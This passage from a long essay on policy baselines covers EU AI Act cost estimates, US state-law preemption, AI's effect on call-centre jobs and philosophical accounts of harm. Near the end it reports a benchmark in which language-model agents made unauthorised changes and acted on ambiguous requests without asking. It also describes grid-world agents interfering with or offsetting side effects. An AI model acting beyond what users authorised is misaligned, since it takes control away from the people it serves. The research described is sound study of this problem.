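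"Wait until we know more" describes the letter better than the ban. The letter set out work to be done during the pause and, on one reading, made a return to training depend on the results. The ban would have expired in 2035 whether or not anyone had learned more. Its fixed end date avoids Barnett's worry about an indefinite pause. The ban would also have been much easier to enforce. A company facing a penalty under a state law could have cited the federal statute in court, while the pause required competing laboratories, some of them abroad, to stop together.

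Each proposal would also have cut off a source of evidence. Researchers learn about powerful models partly by training them, and legislators learn about rules partly by watching what happens in a state that adopts one. Thierer values trial and error in products, so it is fair to ask why he would suspend it in legislation. He could answer that people choose whether to use a product, while a California law can bind an Ohio company that had no vote there. But a dangerous model could also harm people in Ohio who never chose to use it.

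### Whether someone can accept one and reject the other

If ignorance alone were enough reason to wait, it would be a reason to delay both training the next model and passing the next law. Someone who accepts this argument in one case but not the other needs a further premise, and several are available. A person who thinks only the national government should decide could support moratoria on both training and state laws until Congress passes a law, and someone who trusts trial and error everywhere could oppose both.

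The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter and in September 2026 signed ARI's request to keep the states' powers. These positions are consistent if mistakes with AI are harder to undo than mistakes with laws. The damage from a system that escapes human control may be irreparable, whereas a state can repeal a bad law and Congress can override it.

Bad laws can also be hard to repeal. The Clinton White House wanted to stop internet tariffs before anyone had an interest in defending them, and companies that sell compliance services could come to defend AI rules in the same way. If state laws did cause the United States to lose its lead over China, repealing them might not restore it. These are reasons to think that undoing a law can be slow and expensive, but someone who fears human extinction is worried about a mistake that nobody can undo.

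This argument does not apply to most state AI laws in 2025, because they had nothing to do with extinction. Suppose a law costs companies $1 billion a year and takes five years to repeal, and that there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster over those years. The law costs $5 billion and the expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion, so as a precaution the law is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of the risk. A rule that insurers must explain their algorithms removes none of it. Such a rule may well be worth having because it helps people who have been refused insurance, but its defenders have to show that it does, rather than appeal to the irreversibility of an AI catastrophe.

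Someone could also support the ban and reject the letter because they think companies fix bad products faster than legislatures fix bad laws. That is often true of ordinary software, but it is least plausible for the most dangerous systems, and Thierer himself makes an exception to permissionless innovation for irreversible catastrophes. Hospitals and offices could also come to depend on AI systems within ten years, which would make new rules more disruptive than they would have been at the start. Someone who held this view should therefore have wanted a shorter ban that exempted laws aimed at catastrophic risk. The House text had no such exemption, so California could not have enforced its frontier AI law until 2035, except for any parts that carried criminal penalties.

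## The cost estimates for the EU's AI Act

Supporters of the ban on state laws said that AI rules cost too much, but no official had to calculate how much. In the European Union, the European Commission's staff normally write a *regulatory impact assessment* before the Commission proposes an important law. It estimates the law's costs and benefits and compares the law with other options. The staff wrote one in 2021 for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In 2025 they estimated how much companies would save if the EU delayed and simplified parts of the act.

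### What the estimates compare

The British government's Regulatory Policy Committee explains in *RPC case histories* (2020) that officials can assess a policy only by comparing a world with the policy to a world without it. The estimated impact is the difference between the two.

The European Commission describes that alternative world in its Better Regulation guidelines of 2021. Officials must ask how likely a problem is to persist "in the absence of (further) EU policy intervention", taking long-term trends into account. This is a continuation baseline, and the word "further" means that it includes existing law. Once the EU has passed a law, that law becomes part of the baseline for the next proposal.

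American federal agencies follow Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. According to a summary by the website PolicyRisk, their baseline is also what would happen without the rule, given existing regulations and market trends. Choosing a baseline is more complicated when Congress has already ordered an agency to regulate. Suppose a statute requires AI audits that cost $10 million a year, and the agency requires more detailed ones that cost $12 million. The agency's rule costs $12 million compared with having no statute, but only $2 million compared with the statute alone. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that the Circular lets agencies use the second comparison for the parts of a rule that they were free to decide. The 2003 version, which is now in force, already allowed this. The Office of Management and Budget replaced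 that version in 2023 and restored it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts.

### The Commission's 2021 assessment

The baseline in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) included no European law specifically about AI. In this baseline, data protection and product safety rules still applied, planned revisions of some of them went ahead, and companies adopted voluntary codes of ethics.

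The Commission expected AI to grow quickly in this scenario. It cited forecasts that AI investment in the EU would reach between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, and the higher forecast implied growth of about 44% a year. It also expected violations of people's rights and safety risks to increase as AI spread, but did not quantify them.

It then described its own growth forecasts as doubtful, because they did not account for a possible backlash. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted that the market for facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

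The Commission described a future without the Act in two different ways. When it argued for a law, it described scandals, lost trust and conflicting national rules, but when it calculated costs, it used the market forecasts and left out any laws that member states might pass by themselves. It acknowledged this omission and added that conflicting national laws could cost companies as much as the Act or more. Leaving them out therefore made the Commission's own proposal look more expensive.

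It compared five options.

| Option | Who would have to comply | Maximum compliance cost in 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Companies that want the label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | Companies in those areas | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Providers and users of high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
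| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes for other AI | As in option 3, plus volunteers | €100 million to €3 billion | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. One law for all AI | Everyone | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. High-risk systems are those used where a mistake could seriously harm someone's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants.

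The figures came from a study that the Commission had ordered from a think tank and two consultancies. The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. For each system, a company would spend €2,763 on checking its data, €4,390 on documentation and €3,627 on informing users, or €10,780 in total. The Commission took off about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, and it described this as roughly 4–5% of the development cost. At that rate, complying would cost about €3 billion on €65 billion of investment. The Commission guessed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduces the total to between €100 million and €500 million. That guess affects the total more than any of the costs per system, and the Commission had to make it before legislators had decided which systems were high-risk.

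### The €31 billion figure

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a far higher estimate. The center's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* put the cost to the European economy at about €31 billion over five years, and newspapers repeated the figure.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that had helped write the Commission's cost study, objected to this use of it. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation had probably multiplied the study's highest compliance cost, 17% of what a company spends on an AI system, by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

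The 17% includes two costs that the Commission listed separately, €10,733 for making a system accurate and robust and €7,764 for having people oversee it. Adding them to the other three costs gives €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The higher forecast totals €182 billion of investment over the five years, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

CEPS had two main objections. The expensive requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which its study had assumed were 10% of all AI systems, and a company would pay the full 17% only if it wasn't already doing any of the required work.

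| Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment, higher forecast | €31 billion |
| The same, but for high-risk systems only (10%) | €3.1 billion |
| The same, at the Commission's 4–5% instead of 17% | About €0.8 billion |
| The same, with the lower investment forecast | About €0.4 billion |

CEPS was clearly right about the first correction. The second is less clear-cut, because the Commission left the cost of human oversight out of the overall totals for a different reason. It expected the system's users to pay that cost, not its developers. A hospital that pays someone to check an AI system's decisions still bears a cost, and including human oversight would roughly double the €0.8 billion. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act* that the Commission excluded some categories of cost that its own study had counted,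 and that the Center had missed this difference.

The Center and CEPS also disagreed about small companies. The Center warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it needed a quality management system, meaning formal procedures for checking its own work. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, similarly calculated that the cost would reduce profits by 40% at an average small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% (Voss, 2022). CEPS replied that its study had put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, and that only a company with no such system would pay all of this. Start-ups often have none, so Voss's worry was reasonable for new companies, but his estimate is a poor guide to the average cost.

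Nobody paid either the €31 billion or the €0.8 billion. The EU adopted the Act only in 2024, and its high-risk requirements still do not apply in December 2026.

### Work that companies would do anyway

When economists estimate the cost of a law, they subtract the cost of work that companies would do without it, which they call *business as usual*. A company that sells medical software has to make it accurate to get customers, so a law that requires accuracy adds little to its costs.

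Tech Monitor reports that a Commission spokesperson used this argument against the €31 billion figure. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, answered that if the argument was true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." The spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill.

Mueller had found a real problem. If companies would do most of the work anyway, the law adds little cost, but it also prevents less harm. As an invented example, suppose the full set of safeguards costs €12,000 per system and prevents €18,000 of harm, and that each part of the work prevents harm in proportion to its cost.

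| Share of the work companies would do anyway | Cost due to the law | Harm prevented by the law | Benefit per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €12,000 | €18,000 | €1.50 |
| One third | €8,000 | €12,000 | €1.50 |
| Three quarters | €3,000 | €4,500 | €1.50 |

The same gross cost gives three different net costs, but the law is equally worthwhile in each case. Supporters could make it look much better by pairing the cost in the bottom row with the benefit in the top row, which gives €6 of benefit per euro of cost. Opponents could do the opposite and get about €0.38.

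The Commission came close to making the supporters' version of this mistake. It said makers of high-risk systems would have to take above-average precautions whatever the law required, because the public distrusted them, so the true cost was probably below its estimate. Elsewhere it argued that voluntary promises would not protect people, because nobody could enforce them. Both can be true if most companies are careful and a few are not. The careful ones then pay little, and most of the law's benefit comes from forcing the others to catch up. But the Commission would have needed to estimate how many companies were careless, and it used one average for all of them.

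### Delay as a saving

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The main change to the Act would postpone the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI changes would save between €297 million and €433 million a year.

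| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| No duty on companies to train staff in using AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk requirements wait for the standards | €68 million to €204 million |
| Supervision of some AI systems moves to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million (for governments) |
| Simpler documentation for somewhat larger companies | €2.5 million |
| No registration for some exempt systems | €0.15 million |

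In 2021 the AI Act was the proposed change, and the Commission counted its requirements as costs. By 2025 the Act was the baseline, so removing or postponing a requirement counted as a saving. To estimate the savings from the delay, the Commission reused its 2021 figure of €100 million to €500 million, added €100 million for checking compliance, and assumed that both would be 34% higher without standards.

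In November 2025, no company had yet paid for the high-risk requirements, so postponing them saved money only compared with the costs that the law was due to impose nine months later. That comparison is legitimate, because companies would have faced those costs, but a reader who sees the word "saving" may imagine money that companies were already spending.

The 34% came from a survey of companies that had signed up to prepare for the Act early. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, and another two fifths expected smaller increases. The rest gave no figure. The average is 34% if those companies expected no increase, and about 57% if they are left out. But companies that want a delay have a reason to predict high costs.

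The largest saving comes from removing the training duty, not from the delay. Legislators had added the duty after the 2021 assessment, so the Commission had never estimated its cost before. It now assumed that 222,750 companies used AI and that the duty cost each of them up to €1,000 a year on top of training they would provide anyway. If three quarters of companies used AI by 2030, as the EU hopes, the saving could reach €1.24 billion. But wider use would also mean more untrained staff using AI, and the Commission did not estimate the cost of their mistakes.

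Eunews (2025) reported that measures for smaller companies, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. In the Commission's table, documentation accounts for €2.5 million, and the total reaches €225 million only if the training duty is included. The Commission's headline claim in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) was a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but most of that came from changes to other digital laws.

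If the Act's costs were part of the baseline, its benefits should have been too. The European Commission accepted that a delay could postpone the Act's protection of fundamental rights, but called this "proportionate" because applying the rules without standards might be impossible or extremely expensive. This is a fair point, since a law that companies can't follow would not have delivered all its benefits on time. But the Commission gave the savings in euros and described the lost protection only in words, so readers can't calculate the net effect. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as one-sided and notes that no comprehensive impact assessment supported the package.

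The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm says legislators also added new prohibited practices. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that legislators extended the deadline for companies to start watermarking AI-generated content to 2 December 2026, rather than to February 2027 as the Commission had proposed.

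In April 2026, while legislators were still working on the package, the Commission announced a reform that makes it easier to change existing laws in this way. According to a critical analysis by The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, the reform requires less assessment for proposals that "optimise existing legislation" than for other proposals. Proposing a new AI law would then require more evidence than proposing to trim an old one. Whately's presumption against change would not support that difference, because trimming a law is also a change.

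### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency ran into a dispute over baselines when it wrote rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, its economists Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) expected the rules to hurt the state's economy at first and help it later. According to the California Department of Finance's (2024) summary of their results, state tax revenue would fall by $2.7 billion in the first year and be $6.1 billion higher by 2036. Employment would be down by as many as 126,000 jobs in 2030 and up by 241,000 in 2036.

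The department broadly accepted the method but told the agency to state clearly which revenue baseline it had used. The request was reasonable because the assessment equated a loss of about $3 billion with 0.13% of revenue, which implies total revenue of about $2.3 trillion. California's whole state budget that year was about $300 billion, and the same loss would be about 1% of that.

Businesses disputed the later gains. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted a substantial net loss in both the short and long term. The two sides could agree on what an audit costs and still disagree about the later gains, because savings in 2036 depend on how much harm businesses and consumers would suffer by then without the rules.

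It was also unclear how much of the cost the agency had caused. In 2020 Californian voters had approved a law requiring the agency to write rules on all three subjects, as a public comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) noted. State law defines the baseline as the most cost-effective rules that fully comply with the statute and achieve the regulation's purpose equally well (California Legislature, 2025). Under that definition, the agency is responsible only for costs above the baseline, and the voters are responsible for the rest. Critics said that the agency had exceeded its mandate. If so, the agency was responsible for the extra cost, and the dispute about the baseline is about what the voters had asked for.

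### Missing harms, existing laws and rare disasters

People who quote only the €31 billion are comparing the AI Act with a Europe where companies skip the safeguards and nobody is worse off. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns against counting only compliance costs, and gives the EU's cost study as an example. The European Commission itself imagined recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. An assessment that counts the profit this developer would lose under the law should also count the jobs and wages women would lose without it.

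Supporters of a law can make the opposite mistake by crediting it with protection that people already have. Rejecting applicants because they are women was illegal in Europe long before the AI Act. Suppose AI would cause 1,000 such rejections a year, existing law would prevent 600 of them, and the Act would raise that to 800. The Act's benefit is then 200 fewer rejections, not 800. The Commission reasonably expected some benefit of this kind, because opaque software makes discrimination hard to prove.

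The Commission also cited an estimate that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the economy by 2030. That estimate compares a common framework with fragmented national rules, but the Commission left national rules out when it estimated compliance costs. Comparing the €294.9 billion with the €500 million therefore mixes two baselines. If Voss is right, the EU did something similar when it assessed its data protection law, counting the savings from replacing national rules but not the cost of complying with the new law.

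Rare catastrophes are the hardest to include because the baseline has no figure for a disaster that has never happened. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the law does nothing to prevent them. Even without knowing the probability of a disaster, officials can calculate how much the law would have to reduce it to justify the expense. If a law costs €600 million a year and the disaster would cost €10 trillion, the law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 6 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can tell whether a law does that. They may be right, but legislators would at least know what they were being asked to believe, and they could apply the same test to rare benefits, such as a cure that the law might delay.

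Rules on recruitment software, like most state AI laws, need a different justification. The calculation is more relevant to the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But legislators added those rules after 2021, so the Commission's original assessment doesn't cover their costs or the disasters they might prevent.

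## Whether AI has harmed call-centre workers

Anyone who asks whether AI has harmed a group of people has to choose a comparison, as the Commission's staff did when they estimated costs. A *historical comparison* is between people's situation after an event and their situation before it, while a *counterfactual comparison* is between what happened and what would have happened without the event. Call-centre workers are a useful example because chatbots now answer many questions that customers used to ask a person, and the employment figures seem to conflict.

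Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened once before in figures going back to 2009. But Philippine contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

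### Three estimates of the loss

Call the global peak 100, so that employment today is 94.7. Compared with the peak, 5.3% of the jobs have gone.

But employment had been growing for more than a decade before the peak, so the peak may be the wrong comparison. Suppose employment would have kept growing by 3% a year, and that the latest figure is for June 2026, two and a half years after the peak. Employment would then have reached 107.7, and the latest figure is 12% below that. If we assume 2% growth instead, the shortfall is about 10%, and if we assume 4%, it is about 14%.

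A world without AI chatbots is harder to estimate, because the old trend could have ended for other reasons. One place to start is a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant helped the staff. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, an August 2026 review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the assistant raised productivity by 15%. To get from there to a number of jobs, we have to assume that:

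- people with such an assistant now handle half of the world's call-centre work, and each is 15% more productive;
- customers would have brought the same number of problems without AI;
- employers use the whole gain to employ fewer people;
- AI affects call centres in no other way.

The assisted half of the work then needs only 1/1.15, or about 87%, of the staff it would otherwise need. The whole industry needs about 93.5%, so without AI, employment would be 94.7/0.935, or 101.3.

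| Compared with | Main assumption | Employment in that case (peak = 100) | Shortfall today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peak | Employment stays at its December 2023 level | 100 | 5.3% |
| The earlier trend | Growth of 3% a year continues | 107.7 | 12.0% |
| A world without AI chatbots | Assistants save 15% on half of the work | 101.3 | 6.5% |

The last figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If chatbots also dealt with 5% of enquiries without human help, the loss would be about 11%. If cheaper service led companies to want 7% more of it, there would be no loss.

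The Philippine gain can also count as a loss if it is compared with the outsourcing industry's average growth. Employment in the whole industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. That is growth of 7% to 8% a year. At 7%, contact centres would have added about 113,000 workers in 2025 instead of 60,000. Punongbayan acknowledges that hiring might have been stronger without automation. He adds that American plans to discourage offshoring could make clients delay expanding in the Philippines, which would reduce hiring even without chatbots.

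### Studies of AI's own effect

Economists need a comparison group of workers to estimate what would have happened without AI. They disagree about its effect partly because they choose different groups.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, including customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. The exposed group's loss is therefore about 11% relative to its November 2022 level, but about 19% relative to where it would be if it had kept pace with the other group (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 set at 100). Experienced workers had no comparable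 gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends started before many people used generative AI. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The comparison group may also be distorted, because a graduate who can't find work in customer service may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If three of the comparison group's ten points of growth came from such graduates, the gap would be about 17%.

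*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It used difference-in-differences to compare how pay and hours had changed since chatbots arrived for workers who adopted them and workers in similar jobs who did not. The study found no effect, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

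This is good evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring juniors, but weaker evidence that AI has eliminated no jobs. If a Danish bank installs a chatbot and cancels its contract with a call centre in Manila, the lost jobs do not appear in Danish records. The records also stop in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then.

Other studies conflict too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one by Johnston and Makridis that links exposure to AI with rising employment across American sectors, and another by Tucker that finds less hiring of young workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. Nobody has yet established how many call-centre jobs AI has removed worldwide. Revelio Labs' best evidence is that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office employment until ChatGPT's release, then fell behind.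 This makes AI a likely cause, but there could be others, such as companies moving their call centres.

### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

Even an exact estimate of the number of jobs would not settle which comparison defines harm. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. Rabenberg's *Harm* lists Joel Feinberg and Derek Parfit among those who defended the counterfactual view in the 1980s. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of the historical view in 1990 and later rejected it. Matthew Hanser has proposed that harm is a kind of event, such as losing one's sight, rather than a worse state that one ends up in.

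On the historical account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, as defined in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event is harmful to someone overall if she would be better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world is as similar to ours as possible, apart from the event and whatever follows from it.

The historical account works well for workers who lose their jobs. Revelio Labs found that half of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who leave take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Those who earn less are worse off than before, and if AI is the reason, AI has harmed them.

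The historical account of harm works badly for someone who never gets the job. Suppose a 22-year-old in Cebu would have joined a call centre in 2026, but the centre bought a chatbot and stopped recruiting. She had no job before and has none now, so on this account nothing has harmed her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, so a historical comparison would miss most of the damage they describe.

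A comparison with the past also can't identify a cause. Outsourcing employment in Jamaica fell by a third in two years, but industry leaders blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). They may be right, or they may prefer not to blame a technology they sell. Either way, a defender of the historical account needs a separate theory of what caused the loss. *What it means for an event to harm* uses a historical baseline to define the loss and a theory of causation to identify its cause.

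The counterfactual account includes the woman in Cebu, and it excludes jobs that a hurricane would have destroyed anyway. This is probably why it is the dominant view, as LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes it while announcing a new objection to it. An older objection is that the account includes too much. If a bank considers opening a call centre in Cebu and decides against it, everyone it would have hired is worse off than they would have been, but few people would say that the bank harmed them. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* lists this difficulty in separating harm from a mere failure to benefit among five serious objections. (Whether it matters that someone does a harm or only allows it is a further dispute.)

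The more troublesome objection for AI is *preemption*, in which one cause produces a loss that another was about to produce. Suppose a thief takes a bicycle a minute before a second thief would have taken it. The owner would have lost it either way, so on the counterfactual account the first thief hasn't harmed her. The second thief hasn't either, since he took nothing. Immerman says in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, or even the notion of harm. He proposes a version of the account meant to solve it.

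### "If we don't, someone else will"

AI companies are often in the first thief's position. Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people, and two companies can each build a chatbot that would let it dismiss 100 of them. The centre needs only one chatbot. Company A sells it one, and if A had not, company B would have done so the same week. A's defence goes as follows:

1. If we had not built the system, a rival would have.
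2. The rival's system would have had the same effects.
3. So nobody is worse off than they would have been without our decision.
4. A decision harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So our decision harmed nobody.

The argument is valid, and its fourth step comes from the counterfactual account. B could make the same argument if it had won the sale. Each company can therefore deny harming the 100 workers, although the workers would all still have jobs if neither company had built a chatbot.

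Some philosophers answer that the companies do the harm together. If we remove either company's decision alone, the centre still dismisses 100 people, but if we remove both, it dismisses nobody. The pair of decisions makes a difference of 100 jobs, so on the counterfactual account the pair can be harmful even though neither decision is harmful alone. Economists have a standard way to divide such a total, the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every possible order of arrival. Whichever company comes first adds 100 lost jobs and the other adds none, so each company's share is 50.

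This gives a sensible answer to who should pay for retraining. It doesn't help A decide what to do on the day of the sale, because the workers will lose their jobs whatever A does. But it could persuade A to support a rule that binds both companies. The 2023 open letter similarly asked every laboratory to pause at once. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group. The centre bought the chatbot and investors paid for its development, so both may deserve a share too.

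The argument's first two steps are also rarely exactly true. A rival usually needs more time, and sometimes never finishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that B would have had its chatbot ready six months later, and a 20% chance that it would never have managed. By selling now, A permanently eliminates 20 jobs, on average, and takes six months' work from the other 80 people, who lose $240,000 in total at $500 a month each. Under the counterfactual account, all of this is harm, and an extra six months might also have let some of the workers find other jobs. But selling earlier also brings benefits sooner, such as shorter waits for the centre's customers. And if B's system would have been worse than A's, A may have prevented some harm, as a company that considers itself unusually careful would argue.

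A's own conduct may be part of the reason that B is ready to build the system. A's earlier products may have shown investors that chatbots sell, and its former employees may work at B. If so, A is excusing its conduct by pointing to a race it helped start. To judge A fairly, we would have to imagine a world in which it had never joined the race, and not only one in which it cancelled this week's sale. In that world, B might not exist, or some other company might have started the race a year later, in which case A is responsible for the race starting a year earlier. This seems the right comparison for judging a company's record, but it is a poor guide to its next decision, because A can't undo its entry into the race.

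### Three baselines for AI agents

Computer scientists faced the same choice when they tried to build AI agents that finish a task without doing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent a reward for its task and subtracted a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − *β* × (distance between the current state and the baseline state)

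The number *β* sets how much side effects count. The researchers tried three baselines in small simulated grid worlds, where an agent moves around and learns from its rewards.

An agent that uses the *starting state* as its baseline tries to keep the world as it found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal. The agent could have reached the goal just as fast without touching the sushi, but under two of the three ways of measuring distance it took the dish off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world by eating it. This error is called *interference*. Someone who treats every fall in call-centre employment since 2023 as damage makes a similar mistake, since some of those workers left for better jobs.

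The *inaction from the start* baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, but it made an error called *offsetting* when its task was to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. Under most of the measures, it took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. A company that followed the same rule might shorten customers' waiting times and then lengthen them again to match what they would have been without AI.

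The *inaction from the latest step* baseline compares the result of the agent's last action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. It passed both tests, but in its simple form it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole right after that action, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The argument that "someone else will build it" can fail in the same way when a company's earlier decisions set off the race that it now takes as given.

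Krakovna and colleagues dealt with the delay by having the agent forecast the effects of each action if it did nothing afterwards. This method still has trouble when doing nothing would itself be a disaster. An agent driving along a winding road will crash as soon as it stops steering, so spilling coffee on the seats adds nothing to the penalty. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but found it hard to define one that would suit every task.

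A newer test uses what the user authorised as the baseline, instead of what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of the runs, the model made a change that was not on the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to answer a customer's email. When a request was ambiguous, the list was empty and the model was supposed to ask what the user meant, but in 38.8% of those runs it went ahead anyway. This method avoids guessing what would have happened otherwise, but someone has to write the list, and an unauthorised comment on a ticket may not harm anyone.

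## Bostrom's case that no change is not the safe option

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, challenges the view that stopping AI development would be safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that everyone now alive would still die without superintelligence. *The Reversal Test* (2006), which he wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a way to check whether people who defend the existing state have a reason or only a bias. That test challenges people who favor AI's present pace.

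### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord were writing about genetic engineering that would raise human intelligence. Many people thought the consequences would be bad on balance, even if the method was medically safe. Bostrom and Ord suggested asking them whether *lowering* everyone's intelligence would be good. Nearly all of them would say no. They would then have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at a level where a change in either direction makes things worse, and Bostrom and Ord asked for a reason to believe that.

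The general rule, the *reversal test*, applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the other direction would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test rests on an argument about *local optima*. On a graph of society's welfare against intelligence, a local optimum is the top of a hill, where a small step either way leads down. Most points on a long, wavy curve are on a slope, so a small step in one direction leads up. It would be a coincidence if society stood exactly on a hilltop, unless something had put it there. Bostrom and Ord therefore expect anyone who rejects changes in both directions to justify that position, whereas Whately gave the existing state the benefit of the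 doubt.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the *double reversal test*, begins with a poisoned water supply. Nobody can remove the poison, which will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will slowly become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put poison back into the water to prevent this. Anyone who agrees prefers the higher intelligence to the old level, and so should have been willing to take the therapy even if nobody had poisoned the water.

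The story combines two ideas of the status quo. When people take the therapy, they preserve the current level of intelligence, which counts as the status quo on a no-change baseline. When they later leave the water alone, they let events run their course, which counts as the status quo on a continuation baseline. They can therefore reach a higher level of intelligence without ever feeling that they have departed from the status quo.

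### Answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord accept that some defenders of the status quo can pass. They discuss four kinds of reason:

- **Evolved fit.** The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have corrected a bad ratio. But evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, which may not make anyone's life better, and it shaped people for a world without supermarkets.
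- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than American units, and switching could still cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs arise once, while the benefits of higher intelligence would be permanent.
- **Risk.** It can be prudent to leave a quantity alone if a change could do great harm and little good. Uncertainty isn't enough, since the results could also be better than anyone expects.
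- **Person-affecting ethics.** On this view, morality concerns the interests of people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. There is then no general reason to create cleverer people, though people alive today could still gain from becoming somewhat cleverer themselves.

To illustrate unexpected benefits, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music or medicine.

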